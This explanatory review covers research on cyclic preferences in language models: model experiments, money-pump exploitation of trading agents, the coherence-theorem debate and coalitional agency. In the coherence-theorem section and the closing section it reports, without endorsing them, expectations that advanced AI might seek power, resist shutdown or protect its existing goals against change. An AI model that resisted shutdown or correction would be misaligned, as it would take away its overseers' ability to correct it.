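Chawla and colleagues measured the average violation over all sets of three items. They compared it with 1,000 simulated sets of answers in which the only inconsistency came from random error around one ranking. The real violations were larger for nearly every model and task, even when they analysed each wording and order separately. The simulations depend on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so they don't quite cover every possible single ranking.

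The test also detects very small violations. With wording and order held fixed, Qwen 3.6 35B typically exceeded the simulations by about 9 percentage points on the car dilemmas but by only 0.02 points on the cities. Both results were statistically significant, but only the first seems large enough to matter.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Models learn from text by millions of authors and then from the feedback of many annotators, who disagree. A model might in effect follow one ranking for one question and another for the next. It would then resemble the person whose ranking changes from day to day, and whose choices look cyclic although her preferences never are.

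To test this idea, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. Each ranking has its own Bradley-Terry scores, a weight that says how often the model uses it, and a chance that the model tosses a coin instead. They summarised the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. These are the figures for five of the models:

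| Model | Car dilemmas | Isotopes | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The fitting procedure did not converge properly in the cases marked with an asterisk. In tests on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five, so the figures close to 5 are also uncertain.

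On pairs that Chawla and colleagues held back, the mixture usually predicted the model's choices at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most with the isotopes and the car dilemmas.

People's answers to the car dilemmas split into three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 per cent, protects doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking that resembled the largest of these. When a model has several rankings of the cities, they more likely reflect confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

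Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that random errors could produce the same pattern if they were linked across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. A mixture of rankings also can't explain OLMo 3 7B's violations on the isotopes. They were larger than those of any other model listed, yet the best fit gave OLMo 3 7B only one ranking.

If a model does switch between consistent rankings, Davidson and colleagues would not call its preferences cyclic, because it never holds all three preferences in the cycle at once. A trader could still make money from it. Suppose the model picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each offer, with equal probability, and pays $1 for any swap to an option it then ranks higher. If the trader offers A for B, C for A and B for C in turn, repeating each offer until the model accepts, the model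 will accept two-thirds of the time. After 4.5 offers on average, it will have its original option back and $3 less. If it kept to one ranking for the whole conversation, it would stop trading when it reached its favourite.

### Portfolios and prices

Cycles are much rarer when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its risk. They checked whether a model that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Ties aside, a model that didn't had cyclic preferences. Eleven models preferred the first to the third at least 95 per cent of the time, including four that always did. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so 86 per cent of the time.

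The same models were easily influenced by irrelevant details. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models still strongly favoured one of the labels. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both, changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out the effect of position by asking each question with the options in both orders. A trader might instead use the order to move a model between portfolios it liked almost equally.

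In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. They described a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between them if the second cost $60 more.

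No model gave answers that all fitted a single set of values. The best-fitting values were off by an average of 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms. But the two kinds of question clearly led to opposite choices in only one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

Ford and colleagues also compared a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers comparing the first offer with a third and the third with the second. The differences round a full circle should add up to zero, like the leads in a reward model. For Claude Opus 4.8, the direct answer and the sum differed by more than chance in 69 per cent of cases, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 4 of 96.

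### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things. Buchanan and Foster look at which option a model prefers, Chawla and colleagues at how often it chooses that option, and Ford and colleagues at how much more it says the option is worth. A model can be consistent on the first measure but not on the others. Gemma 4 31B kept to a consistent order in 97 per cent of Buchanan and Foster's cases, but Chawla and colleagues found that it violated strong stochastic transitivity on all four of their tasks by more than random error would explain.

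The tasks differ too. A portfolio has only two features, both numerical, and a simple formula that trades return against risk accounts for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences. The people in the car dilemmas differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are obeying the law, so a model has more room to weigh different features in different comparisons, as Mr. S. does with rank and salary.

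Cycles can also distort tests in which one model judges the answers of others. These tests often compare every system with the same baseline. In *Investigating Non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yi Xu and colleagues showed that the ranking can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose the judge prefers system A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B, because C beats A and B loses to A. With C as the baseline, B ranks above A, because B beats C and A loses to C, even though the judge prefers A to B.

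More capable models seem to be more consistent, at least in some respects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models' preferences were more coherent and fitted a single utility scale better. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes research in which models complied better with the axioms of rational choice when they reasoned more before answering. However, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and human-like answers are not necessarily consistent.

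In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between cards from the deck-building game Dominion. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, however they worded the question, while GPT-3.5 sometimes chose to keep it. Both models are now old, and a model that says it would remove a cycle may still choose inconsistently afterwards.

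### Has anyone run a money pump on a model?

Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that money pumps could directly exploit language models' intransitive preferences, and that Dutch books could exploit their inconsistent probability estimates.

Such a result matters to anyone who lets a model trade for them. But as with Mr. S., a pump doesn't show that the model's preferences are at fault unless the model knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. The experimenter would also have to check that the model wasn't just favouring whichever option came first.

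*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that language models can be shown to be exploitable without an experiment, because any system that chooses by predicting the next word is bound to have intransitive preferences. Four of Buchanan and Foster's models had no cycles among the portfolios tested, but they could have cycles elsewhere, so this result doesn't refute the argument. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how common the cycles are or how much a model would lose because of them. An AI agent can also write down a ranking and look it up before each choice, so that its choices no longer depend only on predicting the next word.

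### Would losing money make AI systems consistent?

Many people expect capable AI systems to stop having cyclic preferences because the cycles cause losses. This prediction doesn't depend on cyclic preferences being irrational, only on the losses being large enough that someone who can remove the cycles wants to.

The case is strongest for agents that trade. Buchanan and Foster point out that a cycle in an agent's choices could lose money for the person it works for. Software could search for such cycles by trying huge numbers of offers. The agent's owner would notice the losses and complain or switch to another product, which would give the developer a reason to fix the agent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) mentions the similar idea that markets might drive out people with intransitive preferences. A cycle can cost money even when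 nobody exploits it. For example, an agent that moves a company's files from one service to a second, then to a third and back to the first, pays for every move.

Developers can also change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have either of two attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets.

But this argument covers only cycles that cause losses. Nobody loses money if a model's taste in jokes is cyclic. And an agent could avoid losses without losing the cycle, for example by keeping a record of what it has owned and refusing to pay to get any of it back. Gustafsson's premise that being exploitable in one possible situation makes preferences irrational in every situation doesn't fix this, because a prediction about AI systems depends on the situations they will actually face.

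### Do any theorems show this?

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to do worse by its own standards than it could have done. Many of these writers expect such maximisers to seek power and resist being shut down.

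The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorems exist. The best known of those cited, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. It isn't about exploitation. Another, the *complete class theorem*, does show that certain agents must maximise expected utility or do worse than they could have, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

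Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but Thornley points out that their conclusions aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive premises that could be false.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has A, prefers it to A-minus, and can't compare B with either. It might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that it could follow a simple rule of never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A-minus and keep B. This wouldn't go against any of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

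Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without going against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Mr. S.'s strict preferences aren't transitive. In the Upfront Money Pump, he would have to refuse every offer to follow the rule, including C, which he likes less than B but prefers to A. For him, the rule is a form of resolute choice. Thornley's defence of agents with gaps in their preferences therefore doesn't extend to agents with cyclic preferences.

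One critic answered Thornley with a short theorem about cycles. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every swap, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to make it. Suppose also that the agent would pay to swap A for C and to swap C for B, and would swap B for A at a price of zero. The three prices add up to more than zero, so a trader can collect that amount and leave the agent with A again. An agent that nobody can exploit this way therefore can't have such a cycle.

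Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it supports only acyclicity, a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap and that its prices never change. And it treats each swap separately, so it doesn't allow for an agent that foresees the whole series and stops partway through.

The critic thinks the dispute over whether "coherence theorems" exist is partly about words, since every theorem starts from assumptions. They agree with Thornley that completeness is doubtful. They also think anyone arguing that AI is dangerous has to show separately that AI systems will pursue goals at all.

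Thornley has since become less confident that advanced AI systems would know in advance which trades they will be offered. If they don't, simple money pumps may work on them, which gives them or their developers some reason to remove cyclic preferences.

It therefore seems plausible that capable AI systems will lose the cycles that leave them worse off, but it doesn't follow that they will maximise expected utility. A committee whose members each have a veto, like the ones Wentworth describes, has no cycles but may have many gaps in its preferences.

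### What if an agent is a coalition?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks we should understand every intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and each smaller agent as a coalition too. He hopes one theory can describe the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country.

On the standard view, when agents that maximise expected utility merge, the merged agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Ngo finds this too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and two slices are worth exactly twice as much to them as one. If the weights favour one of them, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss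 a coin, but the loser would then want to back out. Each also has a reason to lie about how much they want the cake.

Ngo therefore expects coalition members to choose procedures in which each member does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. For larger coalitions, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to decide between values.

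Critics reply that capable agents would find a better deal. Alice and Bob could agree in advance to give all the cake to whoever needs fewer resources to supply, and both could expect more than half of what they would get alone with all the resources. More generally, a deal that can't be improved for both usually amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answers that somebody would need the power to carry out the deal, and that the others might not trust anyone with that much power. AI systems might solve this by building a joint successor and checking its code together. Ngo thinks that would work only if the successor's goals were written out explicitly, which they aren't in a neural network.

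Ngo's theory suggests how an agent could show cyclic preferences without being confused, though the theory isn't about cycles. One voting method Ngo discusses is to pick a member at random and follow that member's choice. If a coalition whose members have the committee's three rankings did this separately for each decision, its choices would look cyclic. Chawla and colleagues explain this kind of pattern with a mixture of rankings, and they describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". But their mixture includes no bargaining or strategic voting, so their results aren't evidence of either among a model's parts.

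A coalition might also resist becoming more consistent. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers whether the goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems will become more systematic until only one simple goal is left. One reason they might not is that an agent usually has reason to protect its existing goals. To remove a cycle, a coalition must give up at least one of the preferences in it. Its members may be willing to if they are losing enough to a trader, but they would first have to agree on which preference to give up.
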